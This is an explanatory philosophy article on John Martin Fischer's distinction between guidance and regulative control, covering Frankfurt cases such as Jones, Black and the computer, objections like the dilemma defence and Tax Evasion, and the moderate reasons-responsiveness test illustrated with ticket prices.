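# Guidance control and regulative control: responsibility when another party could override but does not

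## What are guidance control and regulative control?

Guidance control and regulative control are two kinds of control a person can have over what she does. She has regulative control over an action when she has the power both to do it and to do something else instead. She has guidance control when she steers the action through her own way of deciding, whether or not she could have done anything else. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer developed the distinction, and in 1998 he and Mark Ravizza published a book that based a theory of moral responsibility on it. Their central claim is that guidance control is all the control that responsibility requires. This claim matters most when a second party could have overridden someone's choice but did not.

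### Responsibility and the power to do otherwise

In the sense used here, a person is morally responsible for an action if they are a proper target of certain responses to it, such as praise, gratitude, blame and resentment. The idea comes from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 named these responses the "reactive attitudes". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Meghan puts salt in Sean's tea. Sean's resentment is appropriate if she is responsible for ruining the tea, and out of place if she is not. On another account, to be responsible is to have a kind of moral ledger in which good and bad marks can be recorded. On a third, it is to be someone whom others may fairly ask for an explanation. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, declines to choose among these accounts and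 holds that his view of control fits any of them.

Two conditions of responsibility, knowledge and control, appear in ordinary excuses. Suppose Kurt takes John's lunch from the cafeteria. If he reasonably mistook it for his own, he is excused because he lacked knowledge. If a bully forced him to take it, or someone had brainwashed him, he knew well enough what he was doing but seems to have lacked control over it. The dispute about guidance and regulative control concerns only this second kind of excuse.

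On the traditional view, the control Kurt lacked was the ability to do something else. This view generalises to the Principle of Alternative Possibilities (PAP), the claim that a person is morally responsible for something she did only if she could have done otherwise. The name comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who set out to refute the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) and remarked there that practically nobody seemed inclined even to question it.

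"Could have done otherwise" refers here to an ability, not just a logical possibility. It is logically possible for a skydiver who has jumped from the plane to float in the air, but she has no power to do so. PAP requires such a power, and exactly what a person has the power to do is often unclear. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber could have refused, in the sense that he controlled his arm and knew what refusing would involve. In another sense, he had no choice, because he was rational and valued his life above his money.

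PAP matters well beyond robberies because of causal determinism, the thesis that the past together with the laws of nature fixes everything that happens afterwards. Put the two together and an argument follows:

1. If determinism is true, no one could ever have done anything other than what she in fact did.
2. A person is responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise (PAP).
3. So if determinism is true, no one is responsible for anything.

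Incompatibilism is the view that determinism and moral responsibility cannot both hold, and compatibilism is the view that they can. The same labels are used in a parallel dispute about free will. In the notes to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, hard determinists accept that determinism is true and that no one has free will, while libertarians keep free will and deny determinism. For a long time both camps accepted PAP, so they disagreed about the first step. Compatibilists looked for a sense of "could" in which a person could have acted differently even though earlier events had settled what she would do. A common proposal was that she could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to.

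Fischer does not enter that dispute and rejects the second step. In an interview with 3:AM Magazine, he defined his position, semicompatibilism, as the doctrine that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility even if determinism rules out the freedom to do otherwise. Part of its appeal, for him, is that people's standing as responsible agents does not depend on what physicists discover. If physicists announced that the fundamental laws, which everyone had taken to hold with a probability of 99 per cent, in fact hold with 100 per cent, Fischer thinks it would be odd to stop thanking and blaming one another because of it. He grants that this makes the theory attractive but is not evidence that it is true. For evidence, he needs a case in which someone is responsible without having had an alternative.

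### The driving lesson

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, illustrates the two kinds of control with a driver, here called Sally, whose car works properly and who wants to turn right. She signals, turns the wheel and guides the car carefully round the corner. She could also have formed the intention to go left, and if she had, she would have turned the wheel the other way and the car would have gone left. Sally has guidance control insofar as she actually guides the car to the right, and regulative control insofar as she has the power to guide it somewhere else. In everyday driving people have both, which may be why it takes an odd example to notice the difference.

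Now suppose Sally is in a driving-school car with dual controls and an instructor beside her. She wants to turn right, and she signals, steers and takes the corner just as before. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor would have used the second set of controls to make the car go right anyway. She shows none, so the instructor does nothing, and the car moves exactly as it would have if she had been alone.

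Sally has guidance control of the car because she guides it exactly as she did when she drove alone. She does not have regulative control, because she cannot make the car go in any direction but right. Fischer marks the difference by saying that the driver controls the car but does not have control *over* it. His main version of the story has no instructor. Instead, the steering gear has a hidden fault that would send the car to the right if the driver tried to turn another way. She never tries, so the fault never shows. He adds the instructor in a note to point out that a person ready to intervene has the same effect on the driver's options as a fault in the machinery.

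Guidance control requires more than causing the car to turn. If Sally had sneezed and jerked the wheel to the right, she would have caused the same movement without guiding it. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, summarize the further requirement as being that the action must come from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" just means the process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

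If Sally turns right into a street she knows to be closed for a children's race, most people would blame her, and would blame her hardly any less on learning that the instructor would have turned right anyway. This reaction is the first piece of support for the claim that responsibility goes with guidance control, but the support is limited because Sally lacks power only over the direction of the car. She may still have had the power to decide to go left, and to try. Similarly, in John Locke's seventeenth-century example, a man in a locked room does not know about the lock, thinks about leaving and stays for reasons of his own. He stays voluntarily and could not have left, but he could have chosen to leave and tried the door. A defender of PAP can reply that Sally and Locke's man are responsible because of the options they still had. Fischer concedes the point and turns to Frankfurt for a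 case in which the backup would act earlier, on the decision itself.

### Jones, Black and the computer

Frankfurt arrived at his case by thinking about threats. Suppose Jones has decided to do something for reasons of his own. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts because of his earlier decision, not because of the threat. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat. One can object that Jones could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so he did have an alternative, though a very unpleasant one.

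To get round this, Frankfurt adds a second man, Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He is excellent at judging what Jones will decide, and he does nothing unless it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide on something else. If that happens, Black will make sure that Jones decides, and acts, as Black wishes. He may use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Frankfurt deliberately leaves the means open so that anyone with a theory of what makes a person unable to do otherwise can fill in whatever means the theory requires. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wanted, and Black never intervenes. Philosophers call stories built this way Frankfurt cases. Black is the counterfactual intervener, or standby party, meaning whoever or whatever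 could override the agent but does not.

Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, gave the story the form that later writers often use. In his version, Black is a neurosurgeon. While removing a tumour from Jones's brain, he secretly installs a device, connected to a computer, that lets him monitor and control what Jones does. He programs the computer to monitor Jones's vote in the presidential election between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. If Jones shows an inclination to decide to vote for Carter, the computer will use the device to make him decide to vote for Reagan and do so. Otherwise it will only monitor him. Jones decides on his own to vote for Reagan, so the computer does not intervene.

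Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, explains how a computer could tell which way Jones will choose in time to intervene. In this later version of the example, the candidates are Al Gore and George W. Bush. Jones's brain first shows one of two involuntary patterns, depending on which way he is about to choose. He then makes his choice, and after that he votes. The computer reads the pattern when it appears, so it can act before Jones chooses.

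Frankfurt and Fischer both hold that Jones is responsible for his vote. He could not have voted otherwise, but that did not cause his vote, which would have come about in the same way without Black and the computer. If they are right, PAP is false. Philosophers still dispute this view, partly because Jones could at least have shown the other brain pattern.

### The actual sequence and the alternative sequence

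Jones's story involves two sequences of events. In the actual sequence, he weighs the candidates, settles on Reagan and votes for him. In the alternative sequence, which would have happened if he had leaned towards Carter, the computer detects a sign of this, stimulates his brain and produces a vote for Reagan. Both sequences end in the same vote, but Jones would not have been responsible for it in the alternative sequence, since the computer would have bypassed his own reasoning. Fischer concludes that responsibility depends on how an action actually came about.

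He supports this by comparing two people. A neurologist directly produces every desire and decision of the first. The second lives under a neurologist who would take over at the first sign of a different decision but never has cause to. Neither person can do otherwise, so a test that looks only for alternatives must treat them alike, even though a neurologist actually manipulates only the first. The 1982 paper uses "control" to mean the freedom to do otherwise, so it describes the second person as "in charge without being in control". In the later vocabulary, this person lacks regulative control but can have guidance control.

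Separating the actual sequence from the alternative one also shows how much a Frankfurt case could prove. A person may be unable to do otherwise because something in the actual sequence compels her, or because something outside it would have blocked any other course. Jones's case is of the second kind. If determinism takes away alternatives, it does so through the actual events leading up to the action. An incompatibilist can therefore agree that Jones is responsible, add that nothing in his actual deliberation was determined, and still maintain that determinism rules out responsibility. Fischer conceded this in 1982. So semicompatibilism also needs an argument that nothing in a deterministic actual sequence removes responsibility. In later work, Fischer examined the features that might do so and found none convincing.

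To find out whether Jones's deliberation responds to reasons, we still have to ask what the same process would have led him to do in other circumstances, for example if he had learned something damning about Reagan. The answer describes a disposition of the process that actually operated, just as "fragile" describes an unbroken glass. It does not mean that Jones could have voted for Carter while Black's computer was running.

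Fischer traces the disagreement over which kind of control matters to two views of what people value in being responsible. On the first view, they value making a difference by selecting which of several open futures becomes real. Anyone who holds this view will want regulative control. Fischer prefers the second view, on which they value self-expression. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer 2006) compares acting responsibly to writing a sentence in the story of one's life, and a sentence can be the writer's own even if the writer could not have written a different one. Someone who cares mainly about making a difference need not find this persuasive, and Fischer offers it as intuitive support without claiming that it settles the matter.

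The standby party can be something other than a person, such as the faulty steering gear in Fischer's earlier example or, in another of his examples, a trait of the agent. Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea, deliberates briefly and swims out to save it. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made him swim out anyway. He deserves praise for the rescue because the guilt played no part in it.

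An AI system coupled to a person could have the same role as Sally's instructor. *Designing a Guardian Angel*, by Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, describes a function for cars that leaves the driving to the human and takes over only when it detects an imminent accident that it can avoid. Such a system would allow nearly everything the driver chose to do, so its permitted range, the set of choices it leaves alone, is far wider than that of Black's computer, which would allow only one way of voting.

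## Do Frankfurt cases show that responsibility needs no alternatives?

To refute PAP, Frankfurt needs only one case of someone who is responsible for an action she could not have avoided. He offers Jones, who decides for his own reasons while Black stands by. Applied to the vote for Reagan, the argument is short:

1. Jones is morally responsible for deciding to vote for Reagan.
2. Because Black's computer was ready to intervene, Jones could not have decided otherwise.
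3. So a person can be responsible for something even though she could not have done otherwise, and PAP is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of PAP has to reject one of them. Each premise is plausible by itself, but it is hard to describe a single case in which both are clearly true. Derk Pereboom (2022), in *Moral Responsibility, Alternative Possibilities, and Frankfurt Examples*, distinguishes two main replies. Some defenders argue that Jones had a relevant alternative after all. Others argue that only determinism could take away his alternatives, which makes it doubtful that he is responsible.

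### Why the backup seems irrelevant

Frankfurt supports the first premise by pointing out that Jones would have made the same decision without Black. Jones's lack of alternatives therefore does not help explain his decision, and Frankfurt thinks it "quite gratuitous" to give that lack any weight in judging him.

People do excuse someone who truthfully says that he couldn't have done anything else. Frankfurt thinks they do so because they assume this is why he acted, and it would be disingenuous to offer the excuse if one had really acted for quite different reasons. Frankfurt therefore proposes replacing PAP with a weaker principle, on which having no alternative excuses someone when that is the *only* reason he acted. If determinism removes alternatives, the same principle without the word "only" would excuse everyone in a deterministic world. Frankfurt's version does not excuse a person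 who had no choice but acted because he really wanted to.

Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, takes a general statement of Frankfurt's idea from the philosopher David Palmer: if a fact is irrelevant to the causal explanation of a person's action, it is irrelevant to her responsibility. This is too strong as it stands. Suppose Jones breaks a promise for personal gain, knowing that it is wrong. He would have done the same if he had thought it permissible, so his knowledge does not explain his action, but it does make him more blameworthy.

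Carolina Sartorio has another counterexample. A man wants a runaway train to kill someone tied up beyond the point where the main track and a side track rejoin. He has reason to think that a piece of the main track is missing and would derail the train, so he switches the train to the side track. If the piece is missing, he is responsible for the death. If someone has secretly repaired the track, so that the train would have killed the victim on either route, it seems that he is not responsible, even though the train doesn't use that stretch of track in either case.

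Fischer responds by narrowing the principle. On his version, facts that do not help to explain an action may affect how much someone is to blame, or for exactly what, but not whether she is responsible for anything to any degree. This deals with the counterexamples and still implies that Black's presence cannot free Jones of all responsibility. But it does not settle whether Jones is responsible for *voting for Reagan* or only for something close to it that he could have avoided.

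### Locke's locked room

The same question about what exactly a person is responsible for undermines Locke's example of the man who willingly stays in a locked room. In Locke's telling, someone carries the man there asleep, he wakes to find himself with a person he has longed to see, and the lock plays no part in why he stays.

Suppose the man in the locked room had promised to be somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes blaming him for staying from blaming him for deciding to stay. It is not clear that he is to blame for staying, since the door was locked. He may well be to blame for deciding to stay, but he could have avoided that decision. So the story contains no act that was both unavoidable and his fault.

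Black's device removes this difficulty because it would act on the decision itself. Frankfurt later described a case that does the same without an intervener. A man takes a drug because he expects to enjoy it. He does not know that he is already addicted, and that if he had not decided to take the drug on his own, the addiction would have made him decide to take it and then do so. The addiction has no effect on his actual decision, so he decides exactly as someone who was not addicted would.

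To refute defenders of PAP, a Frankfurt case must also involve an action for which the person's responsibility does not derive from an earlier choice. A drunk man may be unable to stop himself from punching someone and still be responsible for it, because he could have chosen not to drink. Defenders of PAP have long allowed for this by counting earlier alternatives.

### Flickers of freedom

Black's computer rules out a vote for Carter, but it leaves Jones some small alternatives, which Fischer calls "flickers of freedom". For example, Jones could have shown the brain pattern that comes before a Carter vote, which is the sign the computer is set to detect. But that pattern is involuntary and comes before he has chosen anything, so it is hard to see how the mere possibility of it could make him responsible for what he chose a moment later.

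The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a better version from a 1984 article by the philosopher Naylor. Jones could have failed to vote for Reagan *on his own*, because if he had leaned towards Carter, the computer would have made him vote for Reagan. On this view, Jones is responsible specifically for voting for Reagan on his own, and he could have avoided that. Frankfurt had already allowed that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes, but he thought this unimportant because Jones performs the same action in either case.

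Fischer answers that an alternative must be *robust*, meaning the sort of thing that could make a person responsible. In *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Fischer (2012) says it must at least involve voluntary behaviour. Jones's alternative does not, because if the computer had intervened, it would have taken over his brain, and he would not have done anything better or wiser than he actually did. Fischer compares such alternatives to a pilgrim's option of starting out at 7:05 instead of 7:00, which is real but has nothing to do with what makes the pilgrimage worthwhile. He concedes that no one has produced a case with literally no alternatives in which the person still seems responsible.

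Pereboom sets a stricter test. According to *On Robust Alternate Possibilities and the Tax Evasion Case*, he counts an alternative as robust if the agent could have acted in a way she knew would leave her without responsibility for what she did. Pereboom has since revised the wording, but he still requires PAP's defenders to point to a robust alternative.

Some defenders of PAP reply that people can be responsible for omissions as well as actions, and Michael Robinson argues that an omission can be a robust alternative. Jones can understand, without knowing about Black, that he cannot be blamed for deciding on Reagan if he does not decide on Reagan. If he had held back, he would have omitted to make that decision himself, and whatever the computer then did to his brain would not have been his doing.

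How good this reply is depends on when the computer would step in. If it would step in only after Jones deliberately held back or began to decide against Reagan, he would have done something that could clear him of blame. If an involuntary brain pattern were enough to trigger it, his failure to decide would seem more like something that happened to him. Others say that a flicker matters only because it shows that nothing determined Jones's choice. On that view, the absence of determinism makes him responsible, and the alternative is only evidence of that absence.

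Frankfurt's supporters therefore have a reason to make the device act as early as possible. But a device that acts early has to respond to a sign of a choice that Jones has not yet made.

### The dilemma about the prior sign

In a footnote, Frankfurt explains how Black might know what Jones is about to decide. When Jones has faced this choice before, his face has always twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet argue that the case fails whether or not such a sign determines the choice that follows.

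Suppose the Reagan pattern in Jones's brain determines his choice. Once the pattern has appeared, the laws of nature rule out his choosing Carter, so the computer does not need to intervene. But an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible for a choice that an involuntary event in his brain had already settled. Insisting that he is responsible would assume that determinism and responsibility are compatible, which is the point in dispute, so the first premise of Frankfurt's argument is left without support.

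Now suppose that the pattern only makes a vote for Reagan very likely. Jones shows the pattern, so the computer does not intervene, but in the moment that remains he can still choose Carter. Even if the computer could cut that choice short in time, he could have begun to make it. An incompatibilist can agree that this Jones is responsible, but he had an alternative that was much more than a flicker, so the second premise is false in this case.

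Frankfurt correctly pointed out that earlier events need not determine the twitch, but this does not answer the objection, which concerns the link between the twitch and the choice after it. The objection is now known as the dilemma defence. Philosophers were still proposing new versions of it in 2026, including one directed at all standard Frankfurt cases, whether or not they use a prior sign.

### Fischer's case in a deterministic world

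Fischer (2012), in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, replies by accepting that the sign determines the choice and drawing a more modest conclusion. In his version of the case, Black wants Jones to vote for Barack Obama and not for Mitt Romney. Jones involuntarily raises his left eyebrow if he is going to choose Obama and his right eyebrow if he is going to choose Romney. Determinism is true in this case, but Fischer leaves open whether determinism by itself takes away anyone's alternatives.

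Jones raises his left eyebrow. Because determinism is true, Black can be sure that Jones will choose Obama, so he does not intervene. If Jones had raised his right eyebrow, the device would have stimulated his brain and made him choose Obama anyway. Fischer concludes that determinism and Black's readiness to intervene *together* leave Jones unable to choose Romney at the moment of choice.

Fischer then asks the incompatibilist to agree only that *if* Jones is not responsible, this is not because he lacked alternatives. Cohen describes the aim in the same way in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*. Black's readiness to intervene helped to remove the alternatives but had no part in producing the choice. Since this leaves open whether Jones is responsible, a separate argument must show that determinism does not undermine responsibility in some other way.

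Randolph Clarke is suspicious of the step from Frankfurt cases to deterministic cases, for much the same reason that Fischer conceded in 1982. Black plays no part in bringing about Jones's decision, whereas in a deterministic world the process that brings about a decision also makes it inevitable.

Fischer replies that determinism does not explain why Jones chose Obama, since it is only a general feature of whatever chain of causes led to the choice. In response to a more careful version of the objection, he grants that particular links in that chain are part of what made it impossible for Jones to choose anyone except Obama, and that those links help to explain the choice. He concludes that a factor that removes alternatives undermines responsibility only if it belongs to an explanation that involves something that undermines responsibility in its own right.

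Fischer acknowledges that incompatibilists think determinism is such a thing. He asks why losing alternatives through determinism should matter if lacking them does not matter in itself. Clarke can answer that determinism works through the actual sequence, whereas Black's computer does nothing. So Fischer's case gives no independent reason to think that someone in a deterministic world is responsible. It can show at most that the argument should be about how determinism affects the actual sequence, and an incompatibilist who never thought alternatives mattered much can accept that.

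### Cases that leave the choice undetermined

Other philosophers tried to keep Jones's choice undetermined and still remove his alternatives. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (Mele and Robb 1998) describes a case constructed for this purpose that does not need a prior sign. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will cause him to decide on Reagan at a particular moment, unless he makes that decision on his own at that moment. The process does not monitor Jones's thinking or interfere with it. Nothing determines how Jones's deliberation will end, and at the crucial moment he decides on Reagan on his own, so Black's process does not produce the decision.

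To rule out the possibility that Jones's deliberation was about to end in a decision for Carter, Black's process must also have neutralised any events in Jones's brain that could have amounted to a different decision. David Hunt's example relies entirely on this kind of blockage. Something has closed every neural pathway except the one that leads to Jones's actual decision. By chance, his thoughts are following that pathway anyway, so they never run into a barrier. The closed pathways are like the locked door in Locke's example, except that they are inside the man's head.

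Critics ask how blockage differs from the structure of Jones's brain determining his choice. If it does not differ, blockage cases give an incompatibilist the same reason to deny responsibility as cases in which a sign determines the choice. A supporter can say that the barriers do not *cause* the decision, just as the walls of a tunnel do not push a car through it. But determinism concerns what can happen given the past and the laws of nature. If the barriers are in place and Jones must decide something, only one decision can happen.

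In the voting case, the computer reads a sign of the choice Jones is about to make, whereas in Pereboom's case, Tax Evasion, the device looks for something a man would need before he could choose differently.

Joe is thinking about claiming an illegal tax deduction and is inclined to do it. He could change his mind only if a moral reason occurred to him with a certain force. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him, and if one did, he might still decide to cheat. Without Joe's knowledge, a neuroscientist has implanted a device that would respond to a moral reason of that force by stimulating his brain so that he chose to cheat. No such reason occurs to him, and he decides to cheat without the device ever doing anything.

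Joe's decision was not determined, because a strong moral reason could have occurred to him at any point until he made it. Yet he could not have decided to be honest, because he would first have needed a strong moral reason, which would have set off the device. Philosophers call this a buffer case because the device would stop Joe at an intermediate mental state that he would have to pass through before he could choose otherwise. Fischer regards buffer cases as the most promising of the indeterministic examples, although he has not argued that they succeed.

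The moral reason could still have occurred to Joe, which again raises the question of whether this alternative is robust. Moya (2014), in *Doing One's Best, Alternative Possibilities, and Blameworthiness*, defends PAP against this case by appealing to the idea of doing one's best. Joe could presumably have taken the moral side of the question more seriously. If he had, the device would have made him cheat, but he would have done what he could, and it would be hard to blame him for the result.

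This alternative is not robust by Pereboom's test. Joe knew nothing about the device, so he had no reason to believe that thinking about morality would excuse him. As far as he knew, he could think about morality, still cheat, and be just as guilty. Pereboom later refined the example in reply to Moya and Widerker.

Robert Lockie defended PAP against a later version of Tax Evasion by arguing that Joe is not to blame at all. Moya (2016), who also defends PAP, considers that argument unjustified. His own defence requires the case to contain a relevant alternative, whereas Lockie's works only if there is none.

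Of the three examples, Tax Evasion does the most to avoid the dilemma, because Joe's choice is not determined, yet he is not free to make the opposite one. But the example depends heavily on the stipulation that only a strong moral reason could have changed his mind. If Joe became like that through earlier choices he could have made differently, a defender of PAP can trace his responsibility back to those choices. If he had no say in it, it is less obvious that he deserves full blame.

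### Can anyone be made to decide?

All of these cases except Hunt's assume that a device could make someone decide or act. Alvarez (2009) argues in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'* that it could not, at least in the way Frankfurt needs. Her objection starts from what it is to perform an action and does not rely on any view about determinism.

If an earthquake shakes Jim's limbs in exactly the way they move when he dances the samba, the earthquake has moved his limbs. Jim has not moved them, let alone danced the samba. Similarly, someone who presses another person's finger against a trigger has fired the gun himself. A movement is a person's own action only if she has some control over it, and Alvarez thinks this control must include at least the ability to refrain.

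Black therefore cannot do what the story requires, which is to make Jones perform an action that Jones cannot avoid. If Black leaves Jones able to refrain, Jones could have avoided the action. If Black takes away that ability, he may produce movements or events in Jones's brain, but Jones does not *act*.

Alvarez argues that it doesn't help to say Black would cause a decision first, because a decision comes out of a person's reasoning or her response to a situation. Even if Black reproduced exactly the brain events that occur when Jones makes up his mind, that would not be enough to make them Jones's decision. Alvarez makes the same objection to Mele and Robb's case, which assumes that causing the right brain events would amount to causing a decision.

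Alvarez considers the obvious counterexamples. If someone threatens to torture your child unless you torture another child, you still have a choice, though an appalling one. She argues that people with a compulsion to wash can refrain on any particular occasion, because otherwise the therapies that treat the habit could not begin to work. The only evidence that a person could not resist a desire seems to be that she did not resist it. Someone can be made to blink, and a blink can be an agreed signal, but a forced blink is not a signal because the person blinking does not intend it as one.

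Fischer describes a case in which the intervention would not make anyone act. If the agent were about to decide against shooting Smith, the intervener would instantly kill the agent by destroying his brain. The agent can therefore either shoot Smith or do nothing at all. Alvarez replies that the agent could still have avoided shooting Smith, which is all PAP requires on her reading. She similarly answers Hunt that even if only one neural pathway is open, Jones's progress along it might have stopped.

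Here too, a lot depends on what would set off the device. If it would go off only when the agent began to decide against shooting, it makes sense to say that he had the power to refrain. If an involuntary sign were enough, he would have failed to shoot only because he was dead, which is a strange kind of power. Alvarez says that whether he shot Smith was up to him because he would not have done so unless he decided to. Her critics can accept that the shooting required his decision and still doubt that he had any control over *not* deciding.

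The premise that action requires the ability to refrain is also questionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an addict who takes a drug because of an urge he cannot resist, yet still seems to be doing something. If determinism removes the ability to refrain, the premise also implies that nobody in a deterministic world ever does anything. Philosophers disagree about whether that is acceptable, but anyone who finds it unbelievable has a reason to reject Alvarez's account of action, even if the account fits the case of Jim and the earthquake well.

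Alvarez and Fischer both think that Jones would not really do anything if Black intervened. Alvarez infers that Jones could have avoided his actual action, while Fischer infers that his only alternative was too slight to make him responsible for it.

### What remains of PAP

A defender of PAP can still hold that responsibility requires the power to refrain from making the decision on one's own, because none of the examples has uncontroversially removed that power from someone who is plainly responsible. She can also restrict the principle to ordinary circumstances, in which nobody is waiting to take over another person's brain. The restricted principle may be a good practical guide, but it doesn't explain why alternatives should matter in ordinary life if they are unnecessary elsewhere.

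Some defenders say instead that Jones keeps a general ability to vote for Carter, and Neil Levy questions whether an unused backup leaves a person's capacities unchanged. Another proposal is that "could have done otherwise" has several senses and Jones could have done otherwise in the sense that matters. Kaiserman argues in *Alternative possibilities in context* that this proposal fails.

A more general reason to keep PAP is also that it is very plausible, and the case against it relies on complicated examples about which philosophers disagree. Fischer admits that it can seem hard to decide whether the examples show PAP to be false, and he does not rest his position on intuitions about them alone.

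A critic of PAP can grant that Jones might have shown a different sign or failed to decide on his own, and deny that either possibility explains why he is responsible. She therefore does not need an example with no alternatives at all. Fischer thinks PAP seemed so obvious because, in ordinary life, people who act freely can nearly always do otherwise as well, so it is easy to mistake one kind of freedom for the other. He says that the cases "strongly suggest" his view but do not entail it, and he doubts that any thought experiment could entail so large a conclusion. A critic who takes this position must say what in Jones's actual deliberation makes him responsible, and Fischer's answer is guidance control.

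## When is the process behind a choice responsive to reasons?

An agent has guidance control only if the mechanism behind her action is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Whether it is her own depends on how she sees herself, and whether it is responsive depends on what the same mechanism would lead her to do if her reasons were different.

### The test step by step

Suppose Nina thinks about it for a while and buys a concert ticket for $100. Fischer and Ravizza's test can be applied to her decision in four steps:

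1. Identify the kind of mechanism that actually led her to buy the ticket. Here it is ordinary deliberation and not, for example, hypnosis.
2. Hold that kind of mechanism fixed and imagine situations in which she has sufficient reason not to buy. The ticket might cost far more than she can afford, or she might have promised to spend the evening with a sick friend.
3. Work out in which of these situations she would recognise the reason.
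4. Work out in which of them she would also act on it, by not buying the ticket.

The third step concerns Nina's receptivity to reasons, and the fourth concerns her reactivity to them. Someone can be receptive without being reactive, like a smoker who sees that he ought to stop but cannot. These steps do not yet specify how many of the imagined situations Nina has to get right.

A mechanism is *strongly* responsive if, whenever there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason and act on it. It is *weakly* responsive if she would do so in at least one possible situation.

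Strong responsiveness is too much to require. If Nina spent her rent money on a ticket, knowing that she shouldn't, she would have seen a sufficient reason not to and ignored it. Her deliberation would not be strongly responsive, but we wouldn't excuse her for that. The same goes for everyone who knowingly does wrong out of weakness or defiance. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, trace the point to Henry Sidgwick's complaint against Kant that if autonomy consists in following the principles of practical reason, we can't hold criminals responsible. They answer that responsibility depends on the capacity to follow reasons, whether or not one uses it.

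Fischer and Ravizza at first required only weak responsiveness. Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, concluded that this early theory was too weak, because responsiveness to any possible reason would satisfy it. In an example from Michael McKenna, Edwina would treat Edward differently only if he wore a Yankees cap. It wouldn't help if she also responded to his singing a Beatles song or smelling of garlic, because those reasons are just as odd.

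Fischer and Ravizza therefore settled on a standard between the two, *moderate* responsiveness, which combines regular receptivity with weak reactivity. They set a stricter requirement for recognising reasons than for reacting to them.

To be regularly receptive, Nina must recognise reasons in a pattern that would make sense to someone who knew her values and beliefs. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane and reasonable person interviewing her afterwards. The interview doesn't have to happen, but she must be disposed to give answers that would make the pattern intelligible. Some of the reasons she recognises must also be moral ones. She would fail this requirement if she understood money perfectly but saw nothing wrong with taking a ticket out of a child's hand.

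An agent is weakly reactive if there is at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates, she recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason. The reason does not have to be moral.

### Four patterns of ticket buying

Fischer and Ravizza used ticket prices to illustrate their test, and other philosophers have borrowed the example. Suppose Nina can easily afford $10 or $100, but would miss her rent if she paid $1,000 or $2,000. She also recognises an ordinary range of moral reasons. Her deliberation might work in several ways, all consistent with her having paid $100.

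| Prices she would recognise as too high | What she would do | Strong? | Weak? | Moderate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and $2,000 | Refuse at both prices | Yes, as far as prices go | Yes | Yes |
| $1,000 and $2,000 | Buy at $1,000, refuse at $2,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $1,000 but not $2,000 | Refuse at $1,000, buy at $2,000 | No | Yes | No |
| $1,000 and $2,000 | Buy at any price, whatever the reasons against it | No | No | No |

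In the second row, Nina is weak-willed. If the price were $1,000, she would buy the ticket against her better judgement, and she would be responsible for doing so because she can act on a reason of this kind.

The third row describes a stranger case. In Todd and Tognazzini's version, someone sees that $5 million is too much for a ticket but not that $6 million is too much. Unless something explains this, the person does not seem to grasp how a price counts against buying something. Fischer and Ravizza allow for ordinary mistakes and leave the question of how regular the pattern must be to judgement.

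In the fourth row Nina understands her reasons as well as anyone, but they have no effect on what she does.

Because the standards are unequal, Nina would still be moderately responsive even if she recognised that both prices were too high but would refuse at $1,000 and buy at $2,000. Her recognition of reasons would be regular, and only her behaviour would be erratic.

### Jones without the computer

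Jones's vote came from his ordinary deliberation about Carter and Reagan, so that is the mechanism to hold fixed. Suppose he had learned something damning about Reagan. If he is an ordinary voter, he would have seen it as a reason to vote for Carter, and in some such situation he would have voted that way. His deliberation is therefore moderately responsive to reasons.

This result depends on leaving Black's computer out of the imagined situation. If the computer were running, the agent would have voted for Reagan despite the news.

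Fischer and Ravizza have a principled reason for leaving it out. The computer did nothing to produce Jones's actual vote, so it was not part of the mechanism that operated. In a situation where it did intervene, the vote would come from electrical stimulation, which is a different kind of mechanism. That situation therefore cannot tell us how Jones's deliberation responds to reasons. It would tell us only about the computer, which would produce a vote for Reagan whatever Jones had learned. (Whether a device that someone carries permanently could become part of the mechanism is a further question.)

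By contrast, the person whose neurologist directly produces every decision fails the test, because the mechanism to hold fixed is the neurologist's intervention, and the person's reasons do not affect it.

Fischer compares Jones to objects whose dispositions would change in some bizarre way if anything were about to trigger them. A sugar lump is soluble even if someone is ready to seal it in plastic as soon as it gets near water.

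Jones's deliberation passes the test, but Jones himself, with the device in his brain, could not have acted on the news about Reagan. Pereboom presses this point with the example of Brown, who considers an incentive to do otherwise but does not act on it. Brown protests that blaming him is unfair because the mechanism he acted on could not have responded to that incentive. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, Fischer (2006) accepts that if determinism is true, Brown could not have acted on the incentive. But he holds that Brown's choice came from a mechanism with the general power to respond differently to that very incentive, and that this power is what matters.

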